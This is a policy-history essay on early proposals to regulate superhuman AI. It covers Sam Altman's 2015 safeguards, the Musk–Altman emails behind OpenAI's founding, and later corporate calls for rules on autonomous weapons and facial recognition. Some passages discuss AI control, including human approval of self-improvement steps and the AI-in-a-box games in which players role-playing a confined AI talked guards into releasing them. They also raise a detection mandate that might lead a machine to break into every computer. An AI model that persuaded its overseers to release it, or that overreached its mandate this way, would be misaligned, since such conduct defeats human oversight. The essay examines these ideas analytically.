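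Requiring human approval would limit how fast a program could improve itself. A program that made itself 1 per cent better at each step would double its ability in about 70 steps. That would take just over a minute at one step a second, but ten weeks if a person had to approve each step and approved one a day. The rule would be useful even if the person didn't understand every change, because the delay alone would give others time to notice that something was going wrong.

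This rule would have been hard to write in 2015 because the software Altman feared did not exist, while ordinary learning programs already adjusted themselves constantly. A program learning a video game may change its internal settings a million times. At one minute per change, a person would need almost two years of nonstop work to approve them all. The rule would have needed a definition of "iteration" that covered a program redesigning itself but not one that was merely learning.

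Some experts doubted that the runaway case, as people usually described it, was worth planning for. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Dietterich (2015) objected to comparing it with a nuclear chain reaction. He mocked the idea that researchers were handling a kind of "Smartonium" that would explode if enough of it were in one place. If he was right, Altman's approval rule would seldom have had much to slow down, so it would also have placed little burden on developers.

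Third-party code review already had working models, such as the independent laboratories that tested slot machine software for American gaming regulators. Binding reviewers to secrecy could also have made this safeguard compatible with Altman's promise that companies need not tell regulators how their systems worked. But reviewers can miss serious flaws. In April 2014, researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a program that protected much of the web's traffic. It had gone unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code.

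A more basic problem is that code review finds bugs, while the danger in Altman's first post comes from a program that works correctly but pursues its goal in an unexpected way. In a system that learns, much of the behaviour also depends on numbers the program sets during training, so a reviewer could read every line its programmers wrote and still not know what it had learned to do.

Altman was "not very optimistic" that the safeguards would work against anything but accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link, and he referred to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments. In the best-known version, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began running in 2002, one person plays an AI confined to a computer and another plays its guard, and they communicate only by text. In several of these games the guard agreed to let the AI out, even though a human was playing it. The games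 are weak evidence about how real guards would behave, because there were few players and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, but they illustrate why an air gap would not be enough if someone inside could open it.

Altman thought that making the safeguards work, "if it is possible at all", would take a huge amount of research, almost entirely separate from the work then going into AI. Dario Amodei, who had read Altman's drafts, came to a different view. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) reported that Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, thought the most valuable safety research also helped to solve current problems, and that researchers could do it much like any other work in machine learning. On that view, an agency in 2015 could have begun by studying the failures of ordinary systems.

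That research is still unfinished. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. This is quite close to a checkpoint in Altman's sense. But OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about the risk, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

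### Rules for the first SMI

Altman proposed three rules for the first superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). It must not cause any direct or indirect harm to humanity. It should detect any other SMI under development but do nothing about it. Apart from this detection, it must have no effect on the world.

Altman did not explain the machine's purpose, but it seems intended as an alarm. Regulators might be unable to find a hidden laboratory, but a superhuman machine might find one and leave people to decide what to do. If so, the rules would also fix the weakest part of his plan for monitoring progress.

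Altman compared the ban on harm to the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids robots both to injure humanity as a whole and to stand by while something else injures it. Altman kept only the ban on causing harm. This was sensible, because a machine required to prevent all harm to humanity would have a reason to take charge of everything. It would also have to stop a dangerous rival machine, which Altman's second rule forbids.

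Even the half he kept is hard to apply. If the machine reported a secret laboratory in a hostile country, and a government bombed the site and started a war, the machine would arguably have caused indirect harm by doing its job. The exception for detection is also risky. The most thorough way to detect every other SMI might be to break into every computer on Earth, and Altman had warned that programs reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

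The rules would also have discouraged companies from building such a machine. A machine barred from affecting the world could not design a drug or even sell advice, so no ordinary investor would fund it. The rules applied only to "the first SMI", which would have given every company a reason to let another build one first. If other projects were hidden, a developer could not be sure whether its machine was the first.

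In 2015 nobody knew how to turn the instruction "do not harm humanity" into something a learning program would obey, or how to check that it did, and Altman said so. An agency could have acted on this proposal at the time only by funding research.

### Money, and a plan for later

Altman wanted "lots of funding" for groups that complied with the other rules, especially those doing safety research. A subsidy can partly replace a fine. In the invented race between two firms, paying each firm more than 2 to pause would remove the incentive to race, just as a fine above 2 would. The payment costs the public money, but it is easier to administer in one respect. A firm that wants the money has to prove that it has paused, whereas a firm that wants to avoid a fine has a reason to hide that it hasn't.

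Congress could have funded safety research in 2015 without creating a new agency. But the recipients had to comply "with all of this", and no group could have shown that it could build an SMI with no effect on the world. The techniques did not exist, and the money was partly meant to fund their development. The proposal works only if a group that is trying to develop the techniques counts as complying.

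Altman gave no sum in the post, but he named one that June in an onstage interview at an Airbnb conference. He said that if he were President Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research, according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic computing research, had a budget of about $7.3 billion that year. Altman was speaking off the cuff, and it would have been hard at the time to find enough qualified people to spend the money on. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* reported that he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research.

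Altman's last proposal was a framework for "a safe and happy future for coexisting with SMI". He thought the most optimistic version was some kind of merger between people and machines, which Musk also hoped for from Neuralink three years later. An agency could have set up a committee on this in 2015, but it could not have written a rule about it. Altman mentioned that machines might solve many of humanity's serious problems, or help people upload themselves and live forever in computers, but he did not regard the happy outcome as the default.

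### Investors and foreign rivals

Altman expected the regulations to work largely through funding. He wrote that most venture firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, so they would not finance an illegal project, and most start-ups that depended on them would comply. He was well placed to judge this because he ran a firm that financed start-ups. An advantage of this mechanism is that the agency would not need to find every laboratory itself, since investors examine a company before investing and their lawyers would ask whether it was following the rules.

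The mechanism works only if building an SMI is expensive. In the second post, Altman thought it more likely that "a group of very smart people with a lot of resources" would succeed than a lone inventor in a garage. The team with laptops in *The Software Revolution* seems to undermine this, but even that team would need wages. If 300 people earned $200,000 a year each, they would cost $60 million a year, which few groups can find without outside investors. The exceptions include very rich individuals, criminal organisations and governments. Governments are the largest gap, because worried investors could not restrain a military laboratory, and Altman predicted that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they became serious about SMI.

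Some people feared that American rules would let another country develop superhuman machine intelligence first. Altman answered that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start and density of talent" of US companies. He also wanted every other government to adopt similar rules, though he did not say how to persuade them.

Whether the head start is enough depends on how much the rules slow American companies and for how long. Suppose those companies are 20 years from an SMI and three years ahead of everyone else, whose pace does not change. The rules can delay them by up to three years, or 15 per cent, before the lead disappears. If SMI is 40 years away, the limit falls to 7.5 per cent. Altman's belief that SMI was decades off therefore weakens his answer, because even a mild slowdown adds up over that time.

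If Altman's checkpoint means the safeguards apply only in the last five of the 20 years, they can make that stage 60 per cent longer before the American lead is gone. A later checkpoint protects the lead better but leaves more of the development unsupervised. Altman wanted "minimal drag on innovation", so he might have accepted that trade-off, but he did not discuss it.

Altman's proposals probably amount to more than a little regulation. Periodic demonstrations and code reviews might count as light regulation, but requiring human approval for every step of self-improvement would not if a foreign rival's program could double its ability in a minute while the American one took ten weeks. A country that obeyed his rules for the first superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would also have a machine that could only keep watch, while its rival's machine could act.

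### No licence and no compute threshold

Altman did not tie the phrase "beyond a certain checkpoint" to computing power or any other measure, although it sounds like the compute thresholds of the later debate. The post mentions computing power only in a footnote, where he suggested forecasting SMI from the activity of the brain. The footnote's figure of about 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second is a rate, whereas a compute threshold is a total number of operations. A computer working at that speed would take more than 6,000 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 1047.

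Under Altman's 2015 scheme, companies would show officials their systems and follow the rules on development, but they would not have to apply for a licence. Tech.co's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* reported that he called for licensing in the Senate in 2023.

Altman did not say what regulators could do if a company followed every rule and then demonstrated a system that alarmed them. Musk's proposal in Providence has the opposite problem, since he wanted regulators who could delay every company but did not explain how they would learn enough to decide.

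### The draft's readers and the press

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts, "especially" Dario Amodei, then a little-known AI researcher. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), was working at OpenAI by 2017, and now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The others included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe; Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to study the risks of superhuman AI. The list includes no well-known regulator, which may partly explain why the technical safeguards are more concrete than the agency's powers.

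Altman predicted that commentators would find his proposals "not nearly specific enough" and said he agreed. He meant the post to start a conversation. Later that year, he and Musk planned a public letter on regulation but never sent it.

The press reported the proposals without examining them much. VentureBeat went through them on the day of the second post, quoted no outside critic and noted that Altman had set no deadline. Its reporter misunderstood the first proposal, describing a system for "measuring the benefit" of machine intelligence when Altman had wanted to find out who was building it. Dataconomy's headline said he was jumping on a "bandwagon", but the article is a fairly neutral summary that omits the development safeguards and the research funding. Both outlets grouped him with Musk and Bill Gates as another famous person worried about AI. More than a decade later, Platformer's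 *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, which has remained much better known than his proposals.

Altman replied to sceptics indirectly in his next post, *Technology predictions*, which collected famous mistakes about the future, such as Lord Kelvin's supposed remark that X-rays were a hoax. He said some of the quotations were probably apocryphal. The last entry was that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015. The list cannot show that this view was wrong too, since people have also dismissed many ideas that really were ridiculous. The second-to-last entry was a mistake in the other direction, a November 2013 prediction that Bitcoin would be trading at $10,000 or more by the end of 2014.

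## Why did Altman and Musk turn from asking for rules to building a laboratory?

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after his post proposing a regulator, Altman emailed Musk to suggest that Y Combinator start a laboratory to develop AI. He had concluded that nobody could stop the technology, and he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. The two men had already begun a letter asking the US government for regulation. They put it aside until the laboratory was running, and they seem never to have published it.

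The emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's founding purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails are good evidence of what the men told each other at the time, but the account Musk's lawyers built around them is weaker evidence because it was one side's case.

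### The email of 25 May

In a message to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, but the staff would earn what people at a successful start-up earn. He ended, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

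In March, Altman had asked governments to slow down the bad AI developers and speed up the good ones. A law can do that even if, as he now argued, nobody can stop AI, so his premise was no reason to give up on regulation. The email proposed speeding up the good developers privately, with Altman and Musk choosing themselves for that role.

The email doesn't explain what was wrong with Google. Musk's objections are better documented. According to the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, then hosted dinners to discuss how to counter Google and promote AI safety. In court in April 2026, he said OpenAI essentially came out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for valuing humanity's survival above that of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). This is Musk's own recollection of a private conversation more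 than ten years earlier.

### The regulation letter

Musk's lawyers wrote that Altman approached Musk in early March 2015, around the time of the second blog post, for help with an open letter to the US government. The letter would emphasise the need for regulation to ensure that people created AI safely. Musk agreed, and the two began asking his contacts in technology and AI to sign.

Little else is known about what the letter would have said, and no draft seems to have surfaced. Altman had just set out five proposals, so he would probably have drawn on them. But a letter meant for many signatures might well have been vaguer, because each added detail gives someone a reason not to sign.

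Altman returned to the letter on 24 June in an email to Musk, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The first four of the email's five numbered points described the laboratory. It would aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz govern it. Those five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this was unclear.

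The fifth point was to hold the "regulation letter" until the laboratory had got going. Altman could then release it with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory and suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

Altman's remark about support suggests that the two had struggled to find signatories. He may also have expected to be taken more seriously on AI as someone building it than as someone who funded start-ups. But the delay had a drawback that the email doesn't mention. In March, Altman would have been asking for rules on other people's work, but once he had a laboratory, the rules he asked for would also bind Google, his main competitor, and an official could reasonably wonder about his motives.

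The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) inferred from the email that the laboratory was going to write the letter. According to the lawyers' chronology, the drafting began more than two months before Altman first suggested a laboratory.

The lawyers were inconsistent about whether the letter was ever published. In the *Complaint* (2024), filed that August, they stated that it "was published on October 28, 2015". They dropped this claim from the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in November and left it out of the 2025 version, although the rest of the passage is almost unchanged.

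They had probably confused it with a different letter. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives that publication date, and Musk is among the signatories. But the institute's letter calls for research into making AI robust and beneficial, and it doesn't ask any government to regulate anything. It also came out well before October. The institute announced it on 11 January 2015 in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), about seven weeks before Altman is supposed to have approached Musk.

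There is no good evidence that anyone published the regulation letter or sent it to the government. Altman had meant to release it once the laboratory was running, and OpenAI was running by the start of 2016.

### Would a careful builder help?

The reasoning behind the laboratory was that if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, and a great deal depends on who builds the first one, then careful people should try to build it before careless ones do. The weak point is that a new laboratory gives Google a rival rather than simply taking its place, and a company with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Musk later asked regulators to restrain this same race.

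Some invented numbers illustrate what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose advanced AI built by Google would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and AI built by the new laboratory a 10 per cent chance. If each hurries because of the other, the risk goes up by the same amount whoever wins.

| Chance that the new laboratory wins | Overall risk if nobody hurries | Extra risk from hurrying that cancels the benefit |
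|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1 percentage point |
| 25% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 15% | 5 points |

In general, the laboratory does good only if its chance of winning, multiplied by its advantage in safety, exceeds the risk it adds by making everyone rush. An outsider that is only slightly more careful than the leader can easily make things worse.

OpenAI's founders saw themselves as outsiders. On launch day, Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", though he liked the odds. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" without drastic action. ChatGPT later proved him much too pessimistic. But if he had been right, the laboratory might have affected safety mainly by making AI development more hurried.

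The emails also show that the competition started at once. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In a later email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote that the founding team's salaries went up by $100,000 the day after the launch. In November, Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

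Musk's pressure for speed is more worrying than the higher salaries. Salaries do not make AI more dangerous, and hiring Google's researchers may even have slowed Google a little. In February 2016 Musk wanted to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency". That December he told colleagues at Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high." In July 2017 he warned the governors about shareholders who demand to know why their company isn't moving faster, though he had been putting much the same pressure on OpenAI.

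It is also unclear how much safer OpenAI would have been than DeepMind. DeepMind's three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had all signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on safety research, as Musk had. The three may have been careless in practice, but the emails contain no evidence of it.

Musk worried mostly about the power DeepMind might gain. He wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This concern was a separate reason to build a second laboratory, and in some ways a better one, because it holds even if Google is as careful as anybody. It also explains why the founders talked so much about spreading AI widely. Brockman proposed telling *Wired* magazine that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

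However, spreading AI widely is a poor remedy for the danger Altman described in his blog posts. If a machine could pursue a harmless-sounding goal in a lethal way, giving more people the means to build one creates more chances for that to happen. An unnamed correspondent made a similar objection to Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, writing that its approach "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues.

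Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to join OpenAI, replied within the hour. He took the worry to be a sudden jump in AI's abilities, in which case published research could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. He argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short term, if only for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

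This was a sensible response to the objection, but it removed much of the check on concentrated power, because the public would receive the benefits of the most advanced AI while OpenAI kept the knowledge of how to build it.

### A safety board in place of a regulator

OpenAI's founders planned to provide some oversight themselves. In October 2015, Altman suggested a "Safety Board" that would begin with himself and Musk and perhaps add three more members. It would hold the "second key" for releasing anything that might be dangerous. In November, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule.

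A board like this had advantages over the agency in Altman's blog post. It needed no act of Congress, and its members could look inside the systems, while his regulators would have seen only what companies chose to demonstrate. But the planned rule covered release and not training, and an SMI of the kind Altman described could do harm before anyone released it. The board's first members would also have been the laboratory's own founders, whereas in March Altman had wanted third parties to review the code.

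The founders' quarrel of 2017 showed how fragile this arrangement was. They thought they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, but could not agree on who would run it. In September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares. Later that month they had second thoughts and wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he had shown in the negotiations how much such control mattered to him. Musk broke off the talks minutes later. According to OpenAI's timeline, he resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

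Musk was co-chair of a leading AI laboratory when he asked the governors for regulators who could hold back "all the teams in the game". That same month, July 2017, he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a business from 2018, and finally a "government project", dated "??". He seems to have had in mind a government that would sponsor or own the work rather than regulate it.

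### What OpenAI and Altman told the public, 2015 to 2022

Altman's call for a new regulatory agency does not reappear in OpenAI's founding announcement, its 2018 Charter or his best-known essay on AI policy from these years. Parts of his other proposals do reappear, mostly as research or as promises OpenAI made about its own conduct.

OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015 was mainly a recruitment notice. Three days earlier, Musk had reminded Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The announcement described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and encouraged its researchers to publish their work. It said that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly. As a remedy, it proposed a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and it contained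 no requests to governments.

Brockman had a better opportunity to ask for rules on 30 November 2016, when he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI chaired by Ted Cruz. He seems to have asked mainly for public money for basic research, better ways of measuring progress in AI, and cooperation on safety. Measurement is related to Altman's first proposal, that regulators should observe what AI systems can do. But a government can pay for benchmarks and contests without any power over developers, and Altman had wanted companies to be required to show regulators their systems.

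OpenAI asked for something similar in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It suggested that governments do more to monitor AI's spread and effects and to measure how its abilities were growing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which several OpenAI staff wrote with many others and published in April 2020, recommended a task force to study third-party audits of AI systems. These audits were fairly close to the outside code reviews Altman had suggested, but he wanted regulators to require the reviews, while the task force would work out how to conduct and fund the audits.

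OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its principles, in April 2018. Altman had emailed Musk a draft on 2 April, according to *OpenAI's Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*. VentureBeat noted the first commitment, to "Broadly distributed benefits", when Musk first sued. Another commitment bears more directly on why the founders had turned from asking for rules to building a laboratory. The Charter holds that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with AI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is a more general form of the reasoning in the May 2015 email.

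The other is a promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This addresses the weak point in the case for a second laboratory, since two projects that joined forces at the end would have less reason to rush. But nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. Its founders had set it up largely to keep DeepMind from winning, so they might not have thought that DeepMind, their most likely rival, did.

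Altman did ask for new laws in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, but they were for taxing and distributing wealth. He expected AI to do more and more paid work, which would shift wealth from workers to the owners of companies and land. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of privately owned land, paid in cash. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. He estimated that within a decade the fund could pay each of 250 million people about $13,500 a year, or roughly $3.4 trillion in all.

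The proposal was proactive because Altman wanted the tax in place before AI had taken many jobs. It set out a rate, a tax base and a payment, so it was far more specific than anything he had written about safety. He called the coming changes "unstoppable", much as he had told Musk in 2015, but he did not propose that a public agency inspect the companies causing them.

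## What did other technology executives ask for?

Musk and Altman were unusual in asking governments to oversee the development of powerful AI. Most companies that asked for AI rules before 2023 wanted rules on how AI is used instead. Musk also joined a narrower request for such rules in August 2017, a month after he spoke to the governors.

### Robot makers on autonomous weapons

On 20 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries published a letter to the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The letter was about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, was one of the organisers. Besides Musk, the signatories included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

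The founders' request was modest. The treaty's members had set up a group of government experts but cancelled its first meeting because a few states had not paid their dues. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders urged the members to "double their efforts" in November and asked that the group find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilising effects. The word "ban" appears only in the press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the press release.

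This was a proactive request, since the founders warned that "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." But the signatories took on no duty beyond offering technical advice, so a company could sign and still train any system it chose.

Nine years later there is still no treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. At its review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), published in The New Indian Express, is a little more hopeful, but it also describes the United States and Russia as reluctant while most states wanted a binding agreement. Musk's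 proposal for international regulation would probably have faced the same problem, because the countries with the technology have the most to give up.

### Microsoft on facial recognition

Microsoft's request went furthest towards becoming law. Its president, Brad Smith, made it in two blog posts in 2018.

The first call followed a public dispute over Microsoft's contract with the US immigration service. In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, people noticed an old Microsoft marketing post about the contract, which said the service might use facial recognition. Smith replied that the contract covered email and other routine work, but some critics still wanted Microsoft to cancel it. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), published on 13 July, he argued that it was more sensible "to ask an elected government to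 regulate companies" than to ask companies to regulate a government.

Microsoft president Brad Smith asked Congress to create a bipartisan commission of experts on facial recognition. His questions for it included whether police systems should have to reach a minimum accuracy, whether shops should have to tell customers that cameras are identifying them, and whether people should have legal rights when a system misidentifies them. He admitted that it was unusual for a company to ask for regulation of its own products. Like Musk on Rogan's podcast two months later, he pointed to the car industry's long resistance to safety rules.

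By 6 December Smith wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which companies would have to choose between social responsibility and sales. This is Musk's race argument on a smaller scale, where it is more convincing. In July Smith had said that Microsoft was already turning down some customers because of the risk to human rights. A less scrupulous rival could take those sales, so a company that wanted to refuse them had reason to want a rule binding everyone.

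Smith's proposals also suited Microsoft commercially. He wanted the law to make vendors open their systems to independent testers, who could publish the results. He mentioned in the same post that a federal evaluation had just ranked Microsoft's programs at or near the top of the 127 tested for accuracy. A vendor that does well in tests gains when its rivals have to take them. That doesn't make compulsory testing a bad rule, but it does mean Microsoft risked little by proposing it.

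Smith's weakest proposal would have required shops to display a conspicuous notice and treated anyone who then walked in as having consented. He thought customers could "vote with their feet", but that does little for someone whose only local pharmacy uses the system. He acknowledged that European law already went further on consent.

### From Smith's proposals to a Washington State law

Microsoft, which is based in Washington State, helped draft a privacy bill there in 2019 that included rules on facial recognition. The state Senate passed it, but the House added a requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft opposed that version, and the bill died when the two chambers could not agree. This account comes from *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a January 2020 WIRED article.

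The House and Smith disagreed about when a vendor must prove that its system is equally accurate for every group. The House wanted proof before an agency bought the system, as in drug approval. Smith's version let the agency buy first and relied on published tests to expose bad products. Microsoft could fairly have objected on technical grounds that no system has exactly the same error rate for every group, so a workable rule would need to say how large a gap is acceptable, but the House could have specified a margin.

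In 2020, Washington State legislators considered two bills covering facial recognition, one for government agencies and a general privacy bill for private companies. The sponsor of the first was Joe Nguyen, a state senator who also worked as a program manager at Microsoft. Microsoft's senior director of public policy testified in favour of Nguyen's bill at a January hearing, with Nguyen present. Nguyen told WIRED that he was concerned about misuse of the technology. Washington's legislators are part-time, and he said he needed the Microsoft job because he had three children and a mortgage.

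The private-sector bill failed. The government bill, SB 6280, passed the House 53 to 43 and the Senate 27 to 21 after a conference between the chambers, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020, and it took effect on 1 July 2021. The table compares the text of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) with Smith's December proposals.

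| Smith's proposal, December 2018 | Law as enacted, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Vendors explain what their systems can and cannot do | The agency using a system publishes this in an "accountability report", after public comment and at least three community meetings |
| Vendors let independent testers in and allow them to publish | Agencies must require this of vendors, who have 90 days to plan a remedy for any material unfairness between groups |
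| People review decisions with serious consequences | Same rule, in the same words: "meaningful human review" by trained staff who can change the decision |
| Users remain bound by existing discrimination law | Agencies may not pick people out by race, religion, political views and similar traits |
| Shops give notice, and customers consent by entering | Nothing, because the law covers only state and local government |
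| Police need a court order, or an emergency, to follow a named person in public | Agencies need a warrant or an emergency, and the rule also covers identifying people in real time; a court order is enough to look for missing people or identify the dead |

The legislature adopted most of Smith's list and strengthened parts of it. It also added rules that were not in his December post. An agency that uses facial recognition on a criminal defendant must tell the defendant before trial, and police may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause. But the duties fall mainly on public agencies, and Microsoft's private customers got no new obligations. Microsoft had to do little more than provide access for testing and fix the problems testers found.

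### The civil liberties objection

The Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had opposed this approach from the start. Five days after Smith's December post, it replied with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018), which called for a moratorium while the communities most exposed to surveillance decided whether governments should use the technology at all. Better accuracy would not have satisfied the branch, because a system that never made a mistake would be even more useful to a government that wanted to track its critics.

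After SB 6280 passed, the ACLU of Washington complained, among other things, that it contained no moratorium and that nobody could enforce it. The text supports the complaint about enforcement, since it sets no penalty for an agency that breaks the rules and nobody has to approve an agency's accountability report. The agency submits the report to a body such as the city council, which must post it online. The legislature had also created a task force with eight seats for advocacy groups, but Inslee vetoed that section because the budget didn't fund it.

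Critics also objected that agencies could use facial recognition to deny people housing, health care or food as long as a person reviewed the decision. The ACLU thought this a poor safeguard because people tend to defer to a computer's answer. If a program wrongly rejected 1 per cent of 50,000 applicants, reviewers who caught four in five of the 500 mistakes would still leave 100 people without help they are entitled to. The agency would not have to explain what it would do about the errors, because the law requires that only for error rates above 1 per cent.

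The ACLU also objected that agencies need a warrant or court order only to follow a person, track someone persistently or identify people in real time. It warned that they could therefore watch whole crowds at football stadiums or places of worship "without any restrictions". That seems too strong, since matching live faces against a gallery of known people is real-time identification. The real gap is in recordings, because police could film a stadium on Saturday and compare the faces with their mugshots the following week without a warrant, as long as they did not trace anyone's movements and had declared the purpose in a report.

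Smith gave Microsoft's view in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, published on the day of the signing. He called the law the first anywhere devoted to controlling facial recognition while permitting its use, and noted that arguments about whether to ban the technology had ended in gridlock the year before. He thought the law's provisions on public notice, testing, training and warrants were a thorough start that legislators could improve. He expected some people to say it did too little and others too much. He did not address its lack of penalties.

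Smith's reply is persuasive if the alternative was no law. The moratorium bills had failed, and without SB 6280 a Washington agency could have refused someone housing because of a face match, with no human review. The ACLU answered that a weak law helps normalize the technology. Some evidence supports that concern. Quartz found nearly identical wording on human review in bills that Microsoft also lobbied for in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University told Quartz that companies could "steer the conversation" by getting ahead of demands for bans. At least seven American cities had already stopped their governments from using facial recognition, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*.

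Ten weeks after the signing, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress passed a national law. This limit was stricter than anything in SB 6280, the state law Microsoft had backed, but it was voluntary and the company could drop it. SB 6280 is still in effect, and state agencies have to file their notices with a public board, as WaTech's *Facial Recognition* explains.

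### Amazon, Google and IBM

Amazon sold a facial recognition service called Rekognition to police forces, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had criticised its accuracy. On 7 February 2019 Michael Punke, a vice-president for public policy at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, set out guidelines for legislators in *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. He said police should have a person check every match and should ignore any match the program scored below 99 per cent. He also said they should be open about how they use the system, and the public should get notice of it in places under video surveillance. He opposed bans (ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition*).

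The 99 per cent figure is the program's own measure of how similar two faces look, so a score of 99 does not mean a 99 per cent chance that they belong to the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the program searches. If one stranger in 10,000 scores above the threshold, a search of a million photographs will turn up about 100 wrong people.

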